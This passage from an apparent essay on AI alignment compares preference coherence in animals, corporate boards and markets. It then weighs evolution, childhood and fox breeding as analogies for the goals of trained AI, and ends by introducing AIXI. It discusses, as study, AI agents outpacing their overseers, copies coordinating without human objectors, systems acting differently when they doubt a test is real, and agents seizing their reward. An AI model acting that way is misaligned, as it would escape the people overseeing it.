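Other inconsistencies may persist because they do very little harm. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017), monkeys chose more consistently between foods when they were hungry, and one monkey's choices included several cycles when she was full. She chose only about twice between each pair, so some of these cycles may be noise. But a full monkey loses little by choosing carelessly, so the result fits the view that agents mainly avoid the inconsistencies that matter to them.

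### Whether simpler animals are more consistent

The psychologist Keith Stanovich observed in 2013 that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. He attributes this to the complexity of human thought. A bee may care about little more than nectar and effort, while a person also cares about fairness, manners and what a choice shows about their character. Each of these concerns gives context another way to change the person's preferences. Bales uses the comparison to question whether more intelligent AI systems will be less exploitable, although he doesn't consider it decisive.

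Some simple animals are impressively consistent. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (2023) describes an experiment in which male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, two at a time. Their preferences formed a single ranking. With 45 pairs, the probability that random preferences would do so is

10! ÷ 2⁴⁵ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

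Choices between pairs are a limited test because they don't involve amounts, so they can't show whether an animal prefers more of a good thing to less. The nematode experiment also varied the amounts, and the worms' choices fitted a utility function. But the same species had circular preferences among three odours, so a simple nervous system doesn't guarantee consistency.

The comparison with humans is also unfair in one respect. Much of the evidence that humans choose inconsistently comes from choices between lotteries that experimenters describe in words, a task worms cannot do. People are fairly consistent too when they repeatedly divide a budget between two simple options, which is closer to what the worms did.

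Having more options also creates more opportunities for inconsistency. An animal that distinguishes four foods has only four sets of three that could form a cycle, while a person who distinguishes a hundred goods has 161,700. If 1% of the animal's triples are circular but only 0.01% of the person's are, we would expect the animal to have 0.04 cycles and the person to have about 16. The rate matters more for predicting a single choice, but the number matters more to a trader looking for any cycle to exploit.

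To test whether intelligence itself causes inconsistency, researchers would have to give agents of differing intelligence the same options, or give the same agents increasingly complicated ones. Informal rankings of species by how coherent they seem don't involve either comparison. The evidence so far fits the simpler explanation that humans seem less consistent because they have more complicated options and more reasons to choose between them. Even so, greater intelligence may not eliminate inconsistency, because intelligent agents don't usually confine themselves to simple choices.

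## What companies, governments and markets show

A company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, such as designing and building an airliner. It also has rivals who gain from its mistakes and usually has a stated objective, such as profit. If competition makes capable agents consistent, we should see this more clearly in companies than in shoppers or gray jays. In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2006) explains that economists expect firms to maximize profits because more efficient rivals take a badly run firm's customers, investors buy the firm to run it better, and owners replace its managers.

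### Boards that vote in circles

Suppose three board members rank three possible suppliers.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a company's board has three members, Alice, Bob and Carol, who choose between suppliers X, Y and Z by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences are transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the company uses X, the board might vote two to one to switch to Z, then to Y, then back to X. If each switch costs $10,000, the company would have spent $30,000 to return to its original supplier.

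Elections can have a similar effect over time. One government may pay to replace policy X with Z, the next may pay to replace Z with Y, and a third may pay to bring back X, even though each government's preferences are consistent.

Adam Bales infers that successful institutions can remain exploitable, either because circular preferences seldom do them much harm or because the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. He considers this inference suggestive but not decisive. It depends partly on how often boards and governments actually have circular preferences, since a voting procedure that can produce them may rarely do so.

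If three people rank three options at random, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a cycle. With very many voters the figure rises to about 8.8%. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in survey data from 253 elections in 59 countries. They found one, whereas random preferences would have produced at least 22. It was in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups.

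One likely reason is that voters tend to judge parties by ideology. If the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences can't form a cycle. A board's options don't always lie along a line. When three departments share a budget, two of them can gain by taking money from the third, whatever the current split. So the rarity of cycles in national elections doesn't show that they are rare in boardrooms.

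### Rules, agendas and delegation

A board with circular preferences may never have the chance to act on them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, studied the board minutes of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards were given only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed, and they disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time. Partly state-owned companies may be unusual, but if other boards work like this, executives make most of the choices and the board majority's preferences matter less.

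Controlling the agenda can therefore protect a board from outsiders, but whoever sets the agenda can exploit the cycle instead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and a chair who makes proposals but doesn't vote.

| Person | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
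| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The current policy is Z, and the chair proposes Y, then X, then W in three rounds of voting. Short-sighted voters will pass all three proposals, because a majority prefers each one to the policy it replaces. The final policy is then W, which all three voters like less than Z.

Looking ahead doesn't protect the voters. They know that each round's proposal will be the chair's favorite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. Keeping Z in the first round would lead to Y in the second and X in the third, while accepting Y in the first round would eventually lead to W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. The voters are in much the same position as the academic who foresaw the dean's offers and still paid.

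Ali and colleagues show that, in this example, a chair who can respond to each vote always gets W, given at least three rounds. A chair who had to fix the sequence of proposals in advance would get X at best. Earlier researchers, who suggested that far-sighted voters could limit the chair's power, had assumed such a fixed sequence. Ali and colleagues' general result requires a deadline. It also requires that for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is another that both the chair and a majority prefer.

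A committee like this would look consistent from outside because it would reach W from any starting point, but its choices would fit the chair's preferences rather than the voters'. The survival of companies with boards is therefore weak evidence that agents with circular preferences can thrive, because the rules may let one person's preferences decide the outcome.

### A market that no single maximizer could replace

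A board could also avoid cycles by requiring unanimity, since no change could then go against any member's preferences. But Alice, Bob and Carol would never agree to change suppliers, whichever one they started with. As a group, they would have incomplete preferences instead of circular ones.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argues that a market resembles a committee with a unanimity rule, because each trader can veto any trade of their own goods. A market can therefore be efficient, meaning that nobody can extract resources from it for nothing, without behaving like a single expected utility maximizer. When a market does behave like one, economists say it has a representative agent.

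Suppose Alice and Bob trade peppers (p) and mushrooms (m). Alice's utility is 2 ln p + ln m, and Bob's is ln p + 2 ln m. If each has equal amounts of both foods, Alice would give up almost two mushrooms for another pepper, while Bob would give up about half a mushroom.

Alice owns nearly all of the market's 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. An outsider offers 2 peppers for 3 mushrooms, and she accepts. That night she loses almost everything to Bob in a bet. The next day the outsider offers 2 mushrooms for 2 peppers, and Bob accepts. The market has 100 peppers again but only 99 mushrooms.

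Each trade made the person who accepted it better off, but judging by the totals alone, the outsider seems to have pumped a mushroom out of the market. The totals leave out who owns the goods, which Wentworth treats as a hidden internal state of the market. If we include ownership, the apparent money pump disappears.

The market's preferences are still incomplete, as an example from Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* illustrates. The market gets two offers:

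- Alice gives up 1 pepper, and Bob receives 2 mushrooms.
- Alice receives 3 peppers, and Bob gives up 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers and Bob would have lost nothing. A single owner who knew both offers were coming would have accepted both.

Soares, an alignment researcher, replies that smart traders would not let this happen. They would accept both offers, and Alice would give Bob one of her extra peppers. Even if they couldn't pay each other, they could agree on a policy in advance. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the market gets an offer that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or one that does the reverse. If they commit to accepting either, each gains an average of

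0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499,999.50.

Soares persuaded Wentworth, and *Why Not Subagents?*, the source of the pizza contract, retracts Wentworth's original conclusion. In the same post, Wentworth and David Lorell challenge economists who deny that markets have a representative agent. They argue that if traders are missing out on such contracts, someone should be able to make money by arranging them and taking a share of the gains.

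One answer is that arranging a deal may cost traders more than their share of the gains. They have to find one another, agree on how to divide the gains, and trust each other to keep the agreement. Soares himself accepts that many existing optimizers are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. Real markets are therefore good evidence that a powerful system can be hard to exploit without having a utility function, at least while bargaining is difficult, but they are weaker evidence about agents that could bargain easily.

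### Whether competition produces maximization

Competition might also fail to make an individual firm maximize its profits. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian argued that firms survive by making a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

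Long survival doesn't prove that a firm is well run either. Alchian borrows an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and in each of them one player will have been ahead the whole time by luck. Alchian's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't estimate how far real firms fall short of maximum profit.

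Romer measured the shortfall for one type of decision in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards or score. On the fourth, it can kick for three points, kick to move its opponent further back, or "go for it" and risk giving up the ball where it is. Head coaches earned an average of about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth of them left their jobs each year, so teams had strong reasons to get these decisions right.

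Suppose a team is two yards from the goal line early in the game. A kick is almost certain to score three points, while trying for a touchdown has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring seven. The expected points are equal, but a failed attempt leaves the opponent stuck near its own goal line. Taking into account what usually happens next, Romer valued a field goal at 2.4 points and a touchdown at 6.4, and his estimates put a failed attempt at about 1.5. With a 45% chance of success, going for it is worth

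0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points,

which is 1.3 more than kicking and raises the team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Teams in this position kicked all nine times in his data.

Romer estimated that better fourth-down decisions would raise a team's chance of winning a game by about 2.1 percentage points, or one extra win every three seasons, an effect he called modest. Goff and Locke (2019), in *Revisiting Romer*, broadly confirmed his findings with twelve seasons of data and found signs that attitudes to risk influenced teams' decisions.

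Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) describes a decision in which going for it seemed to raise the chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points, but 44% of the models fitted to resampled data favored a kick. This uncertainty matters for close calls, but much less two yards from the goal line, where Romer's estimates favor going for it as long as the chance of success is above 18%.

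Teams eventually changed. They went for it 451 times in 2014 and 766 times in 2024, according to Fox Sports, which is 60% more often per game. In 2025 they set a record with at least 837 attempts. But the change took more than a decade after Romer's study, and it isn't complete. An article by the Los Angeles Rams reports that from 2017 to 2024 the team went for it less than 30% of the time when doing so would have raised its chance of winning by at least one percentage point, the lowest rate in the league. The Rams still won the Super Bowl during this period, as Alchian might have expected.

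The loss was also hard to see in results. Over n games, the random error in a team's winning rate is about 0.5/√n. For an improvement of 0.021 to be twice as large as this error, n has to be

(1 ÷ 0.021)² ≈ 2,270 games,

or about 142 seasons of 16 games. Owners who judged coaches by wins alone could not have selected for better fourth-down decisions.

Retail chains have more data and can run experiments, but they leave money behind too. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, studied 1,365 products in 9,415 American food stores. A store should charge more where customers are less sensitive to prices. If raising prices by 1% reduces sales by η%, the most profitable price is η/(η − 1) times the cost of supplying one more unit. Within a typical chain, η ranges from about 2.22 to 2.81, so prices should differ by

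(2.22 ÷ 1.22) ÷ (2.81 ÷ 1.81) − 1 ≈ 17%.

Most large US food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though their customers differ from place to place. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by varying its prices. They suspect that managerial inertia is a more important cause than concern for the brand's image. But if customers would resent different prices in different stores, uniform pricing might be more profitable than the estimate suggests. Differences in average prices between chains were much closer to what the model predicts, so the same companies seem to choose their overall price level well but adjust prices between stores badly.

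Unlike the board's cycle, these failures involve consistent choices. Some utility function fits the choices of a coach who always kicks or a chain that charges the same price everywhere. The studies are evidence against the prediction that competition makes organizations maximize their stated objectives, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes them coherent.

### Corporations as a model for superintelligent AI

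Some people compare corporations to superintelligent AI, because a corporation can outperform any individual and pursue goals that few of its employees care about. The comparison can seem reassuring, since corporations are not perfect maximizers and societies have survived them, but it can also serve as a warning, since even without maximizing perfectly, companies have caused serious harm in pursuit of profit.

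A corporation is a capable agent whose members want different things. An employee may care more about avoiding blame than about profit, just as a coach may prefer losing with conventional tactics to losing on a gamble. A team of AI agents with different instructions or information could have similar conflicts. It could vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A, or turn down offers that would benefit the team as a whole.

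A single trained system is less like a company, because training adjusts all of its parts to improve the same score, whereas a company has to motivate people who already have their own aims. Training can also detect much smaller losses than competition between firms can. Football teams take generations to notice a 2.1-percentage-point drop in their chance of winning, but it would be obvious after a million simulated games. However, training detects only losses that affect the score, and the score may leave out much of what developers or users care about.

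Companies are also limited by human abilities. Adding employees lets a company do more work at once, but it doesn't make any employee think faster or understand a problem that is beyond all of them. An AI system could come to think faster and understand harder problems. So a company's failure to find the best price is poor evidence that a much more capable system would fail to find it.

Two possible differences between corporations and teams of AI agents further weaken the reassuring version of the analogy. A corporation needs people to carry out its plans, and they can refuse, resign or tell the police, but a team of AI agents might have no members who would object, especially if they were all copies of one system. Courts and regulators also work at roughly the same speed as the companies they oversee, while a team of AI agents might act faster than its overseers could respond.

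Copies might also agree more easily than Alice and Bob, because they could have similar aims and might predict one another's choices well. That would make the missed gains in Wentworth's market less likely. But copies with different instructions could still disagree, and copies with the same flaw would tend to make the same mistake, which a varied group of people might catch.

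## Evolution and human values as evidence about trained goals

An agent can be perfectly consistent and still want something its makers never intended. Coherence arguments address whether an AI system's preferences will be consistent, not what they will be. Alignment researchers often use humans as evidence to predict what a trained system will want. Natural selection produced humans by favoring traits that spread their ancestors' genes, yet few people set out to spread their genes.

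Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky gave an early version in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). It has four steps:

1. Natural selection favored genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly how many copies of its genetic variants an organism passes on, through its own offspring or by helping relatives who share them.
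2. Humans do not aim at fitness, as their use of contraception shows.
3. AI training also favors whatever scores well by some criterion, without specifying what the resulting system will aim at.
4. So training an AI for one thing may produce an agent that wants another.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so humans can't have failed to adopt them. The same post suggests repairing the argument by treating fitness as a loss function, the measure of error that AI training reduces. The repaired argument relies only on the fact that humans don't want to minimize that loss.

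*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* denies that anything went wrong, because humans have multiplied enormously. It adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs. This is evidence that humans have reproduced successfully, but step 2 is about what they aim for. A species can multiply because its members enjoy sex and love their children, even if none of them cares about fitness. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* describes the usual charge that people who cared about their genes would use today's wealth to raise families of fifty instead of spending it on their dogs and sitting rooms.

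### Why human desires diverged from fitness

Yudkowsky's explanation begins with animals that couldn't plan. An ape can't foresee that eating sugary fruit in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring. Genes that made the fruit taste good could spread anyway, because a pleasant taste guides behaviour immediately. Animals evolved similar rewards for sex, status, alliances and helping siblings. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of these things.

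An agent could in principle care only about fitness. It would eat because it had worked out that starving organisms leave no descendants, so it wouldn't need hunger. But it would have to understand fitness, and biologists developed the modern concept only in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky writes that the single criterion of fitness "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", meaning that selection produced many separate desires, such as hunger, rather than a desire for fitness itself.

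Soares adds, in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily and became a problem only once people could make Oreos and Doritos. Suppose that the sweeter of two wild foods is also the more nourishing in 98 of 100 choices. An animal that wants sweetness and one that wants nourishment will then make the same choice almost every time, so natural selection would barely favor one over the other. In a shop full of diet drinks, they might choose differently 40 times out of 100, even though what each animal wants hasn't changed. Soares expects something similar to happen with AI systems that are helpful today, once they have new options.

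### From possible to likely

Human evolution shows that selection by one criterion can produce an intelligent agent that pursues something else. People often use it to support the much stronger claim that AI training probably will do the same. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as arguing that we can't predict from an AI's training what it will want long afterwards, just as it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream.

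A single case can't support much confidence about what is likely. Suppose we start out knowing nothing about how often such processes produce agents with unintended goals, so that we consider every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. If k of the n cases we have seen turned out that way, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next one will:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no cases, this probability is 1/2, and with the human case alone it is 2/3. If we already had ten equally relevant cases, five of which had produced unintended goals, adding the human case would raise the probability only from 6/12 (50%) to 7/13 (about 54%). Both calculations assume that human evolution and AI training belong to the same population of cases, which critics deny.

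Defenders of the book point out that evolution is only part of its case for the stronger claim. The book also argues that developers will fail to notice some of the differences between what they want and what a system wants, that they will have trouble fixing others, and that some will appear only after the system has reflected on its goals or built successors. AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) gives as one reason for pessimism that nobody can predict from a person's DNA how they will behave in many different conditions, and that engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights relate to its behaviour.

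The philosopher Will MacAskill replies that AI developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can observe a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape a single mind in detail during training, partly inspect its workings, and train it not to seek power. These advantages weaken the analogy most for flaws that show up in tests. They help less in predicting what a system would do if it could overpower everyone, because developers can't safely give it that opportunity and a capable system may not believe a simulated opportunity is real.

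### Pope's objections to the analogy

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope makes the most detailed attack on the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and an earlier essay. Pope mainly argues that evolution never adjusted human values directly. Natural selection changed genes, which influenced how brains learn and what they find rewarding, and each person's brain then learned its values from experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify the connections one by one.

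AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of a network's parameters would affect its score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve that score. The adjusted parameters themselves produce the system's behaviour, with no separate learning process in between.

Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Natural selection can act only on traits that vary, so it could not favor humans who valued fitness when none of them had the idea. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. This makes it easier for training to produce a system that cares about human wishes, but a system can understand a goal without having it, just as biologists understand fitness and still use contraception.

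Pope also denies that modern humans are like a system that was trained in one environment and misbehaves when deployed in another. Someone born today never learned anything on the savannah. Their brain starts learning from scratch in a world with ice cream, so Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs. This is right about brains and the values a person learns, but the comparison with deployment does hold for the genes that make sugar rewarding, which evolved in one environment and now operate in another.

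The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a sudden jump in AI abilities that leaves alignment methods behind. People who predict one often cite the speed of human progress compared with evolution. Pope explains that speed by the difference between evolution and learning. If a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning died with its owner. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genes can change. AI developers don't discard learning on this scale, so Pope sees no similar reserve waiting to be released. He accepts that progress could still be very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own training data, but says that we should study those mechanisms directly.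 One commenter replied that this explains the first human leap better than the later one that followed farming.

Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers needn't worry about these explosions as long as they don't copy the hubcaps. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this reasoning would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since we could dismiss any case once we understood its mechanism and found that it didn't apply directly to AI. That is a fair objection to the word "no" in Pope's title. But as with the rats and the aflatoxins, a difference between two mechanisms matters most when it occurs at a stage the effect has to pass through. All human values pass through learning in the brain, so Pope's argument greatly weakens the inference from evolution.

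Gradient descent does not necessarily produce the intended goal, because it strengthens whatever in the network led to a good score, and very different goals can lead to the same score. In *The Standard Analogy*, a 2024 dialogue about the evolution argument, one character objects that developers routinely succeed in training systems for very specific tasks. This is good evidence that developers can get the behaviour they train for in familiar conditions, but weaker evidence about what a system would pursue in unfamiliar ones.

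### Learning within a human life

Pope and Alex Turner instead compare AI training to the learning within one person's lifetime. Both start with a largely unformed network and adjust it through prediction and reward. Evolution also produced humans only once, whereas billions of people have each had their own upbringing, and researchers can study children today but can't observe the conditions in which humans evolved. Pope once estimated that learning within a lifetime should supply about 60% of our evidence about how training relates to values, and evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

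Turner's main example concerns an old thought experiment about how to program an agent to fill the universe with diamonds. Alignment researchers had approached it by asking how to modify AIXI, the idealized reward maximizer with unlimited computing power. One difficulty is that a program that finds diamonds by looking for carbon atoms in its model of the world may fail if it later adopts a theory of physics without atoms. Turner objects that nobody had shown that AIXI was a sensible place to start. Some people already care about diamonds, so some real process must be able to produce that kind of goal, and studying it seems more promising than inventing one for an agent that can't exist. (A commenter replied that people mostly want diamonds because advertising made them a symbol of wealth, which suggests that even this goal isn't as simple as it looks.)

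Turner and Pope don't claim that people aim at whatever their brains reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member. They came to love that person through rewarding experiences, and they now value the person more than the reward. Learning within a lifetime is therefore a second case in which training produced agents with goals other than reward.

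But these goals are easier to predict. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a world without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving such a person enormous power would change that. If AI systems form values in this way, developers might be able to influence them by choosing what a system learns about and what its training rewards at each stage. However, no theory of human learning is yet precise enough to predict which experiences would produce which values. Turner presents this as a research programme rather than a finished method.

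### What human kindness depends on

Even if childhood is the closer comparison, children start with brain machinery that AI systems lack. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that our ancestors needed to predict one another and used their own brains as a model. They imagined being the other person, and the imagined feelings affected their own. That may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI has no human body and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn to predict people in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which works without the blood a human arm needs.

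They also argue that culture shaped kindness through accidents of history. Christian belief that all souls were equal before God helped to end slavery, for example, and they doubt that every possible history would have led to the same result. They reject the idea that developers could simply raise an AI like a child, because culture had its effects on people with a particular kind of brain. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement, points out that developers train AI systems to solve artificial problems and imitate human text, not to find mates and allies in a tribe.

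In a discussion of one of Pope's essays, a commenter imagined a snake with human-level intelligence growing up among people and going to chemistry class. Pope agreed that it would probably learn very different values, because it wouldn't have human rewards. So human childhoods are evidence about how upbringing affects learners with human rewards, not intelligent learners in general.

Turner and Pope would reply that engineers can copy a principle without copying its history. The Wright brothers, for example, learned from birds without repeating their evolution. If researchers discover which features of human learning lead to kindness, they may be able to build those features into AI. That is possible, but it implies that an AI without those features may not become kind.

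The two sides also disagree about what the variation between people implies. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a bad sign, because an engineer wants the same process to give the same result every time. Pope finds it hopeful, because choosing the kindest of a thousand people takes only about ten bits of selection (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and that person may be much kinder than average. If so little selection makes such a difference, more could make a greater one. Both sides could be right, since an unreliable process can still have a lot of room for improvement.

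People may also behave well partly because others can stop them. Humans often treat animals badly, and someone who had held absolute power since birth might not be kind to anyone. Supporters of the human comparison answer that parents love their children, who are far weaker, and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals. These examples show that a powerful agent can care about weaker ones. But parental love may depend on inherited instincts, and people who give up meat are a minority.

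Norms and institutions supply much of the remaining restraint. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. On this account, societies solve it by using formal and informal processes to decide which behaviour is acceptable and then bringing people's behaviour into line, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences. A cashier who never steals may be honest, or may just know that the manager counts the till. Good conduct under such enforcement is therefore weak evidence that human learning reliably produces good values.

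Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people, and that AI systems remain unconstrained by them. They also point out that AI training depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing data to auditing the finished system. They identify five weaknesses in that judgement:

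- Bias and sensitivity to context affect people's judgements.
- People disagree about values.
- Reviewers have limited attention and time.
- They have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

Human reviewers have limited time. A reviewer who spends one minute on each answer can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so checking a million answers a day would take more than 2,000 reviewers. Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to find ways to amplify human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more work and harder tasks. The talk's proposals include training AI systems to understand norms and having juries of people oversee their behaviour.

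### Foxes, children and machines

Selective breeding resembles natural selection, except that a person chooses the target.

| Process | What it adjusts | How often | Who or what sets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Once a generation | Nobody; whichever traits help genes to spread at the time |
| Selective breeding | Genes | Once a generation | The breeder |
| Childhood learning | Connections in the brain | Continually | Inherited rewards, other people and the child's own choices |
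| AI training | Parameters of the network | After each batch of examples | Developers, through data, tests and human ratings |

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes only for tameness towards people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the results in 1999. In each generation, the researchers bred from about a fifth of the females and at most a twentieth of the males, and they didn't train the pups. The tamest class, foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands, made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70–80% after about forty years.

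The breeders who selected foxes for tameness got roughly what they selected for, and the foxes seem to want human company, not just tolerate it. Like natural selection, the breeders could influence the animals' brains only through their genes, so that limitation can't be the whole reason human desires diverged from genetic fitness. The choice of target probably matters too. A fox can be more or less afraid of people without understanding anything, while nothing in an early human's experience corresponded to genetic fitness. Tameness also remained the target for decades, whereas natural selection favors different traits as conditions change.

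However, the researchers judged the foxes in much the same conditions throughout. The foxes never had the chance to gain power over their breeders, and a fox probably can't work out that it should act tame until the experiment is over. The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence that selecting for a simple disposition can produce it, but it provides little evidence about agents that understand their training or gain new powers afterwards.

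The comparison to breeding also depends on people staying in control. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls it strange that debates about AI catastrophe pay so little attention to natural selection, which could act on AI systems if they copied themselves and competed. *The Selfish Machine* compares today's situation to domestication, and argues that where people plan which systems to keep, even ruthless market competition may not favor selfish ones. But it agrees that superintelligent AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. In that case, natural selection would shape their goals directly, rather than just being an analogy for how training does.

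### Conclusions that change with the comparison

If AI training is like natural selection, choosing a better score may not help much, because the system's goals will depend on accidents of how it learned to score well. If it is like breeding foxes, the choice of score matters a lot, and developers should look for simple dispositions they can measure directly. If it is like childhood, the order and content of a system's early training could matter as much as the final score, and goals that form early might last.

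Forecasts that AI systems will have values alien to ours rest mostly on the comparison with natural selection. The comparison with childhood supports a forecast of more familiar values only if AI systems have something like human rewards, or can acquire the effects of those rewards from human text. If institutions are responsible for much of our good behaviour, even an AI with ordinary human values might be unsafe without outside checks.

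The claim that an agent may not aim at what its training rewarded depends less on which comparison is chosen, since both evolution and childhood provide examples. None of the comparisons offers much reassurance about how an agent would behave with unlimited power, because foxes live in pens and nearly everyone who grows up to be kind still lives among people who could resist them.

In a comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a reader says that childhood is a better analogy than evolution, but that experiments on language models are more relevant than either. Researchers can't rerun human evolution or raise the same child twice, but they can train the same AI system twice with one difference and see what each version pursues, as they have done in experiments on goal misgeneralization.

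## Reward maximizers in theory and trained agents in practice

Experiments on AI systems can test the prediction that a system trained with rewards will end up pursuing reward itself, which the comparisons with evolution and childhood leave open. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, a person or an automated grader gives the results a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently advanced system would take control of whatever produces its score. Others argue that reward only shapes an agent, which need not want reward or even have a concept of it.

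### AIXI

For one idealized agent, the prediction is true by definition. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of the best possible agent in an unknown world. At each step k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until a final step m. It chooses its next action by this formula, where the brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over:

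aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works, and every extra bit halves its weight.
- Σ(q) adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions a₁…aₘ as input, output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Programs that conflict with what AIXI has already seen drop out.
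- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. Each sum averages over what might happen after an action, and each max assumes that AIXI will also choose its best action at that later step.

Suppose AIXI has one step remaining and only two programs fit its history. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. A 12-bit program predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so its probability is 0.8. Left is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and right is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI goes left. AIXI is maximizing expected utility, where the utility is total reward and the probabilities come from program lengths.

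No computer can carry out this calculation in general. It requires finding which of infinitely many programs reproduce AIXI's history, but some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but each extra bit of permitted length roughly doubles the computation needed for each action. Allowing programs of up to 1,000 bits, the size of about 125 characters of text, would require about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ runs. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a much cruder approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man.

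AIXI also does not model itself as part of the world. Its hypotheses are programs that receive its actions from outside. All of them are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. It can learn that damaging its camera lowers its reward, but it cannot properly represent the destruction of the computer it runs on, because in every hypothesis it considers, it keeps choosing actions until step m. A real agent modelled on AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on that computer as an experiment.

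Even the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent needs a qualification, because which programs are short depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfortunate choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. In one of their constructions, AIXI starts out convinced that departing from some arbitrary routine will lead to permanent zero reward, so it never does and never finds out that this is false.

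### The argument that an advanced agent would take over its reward

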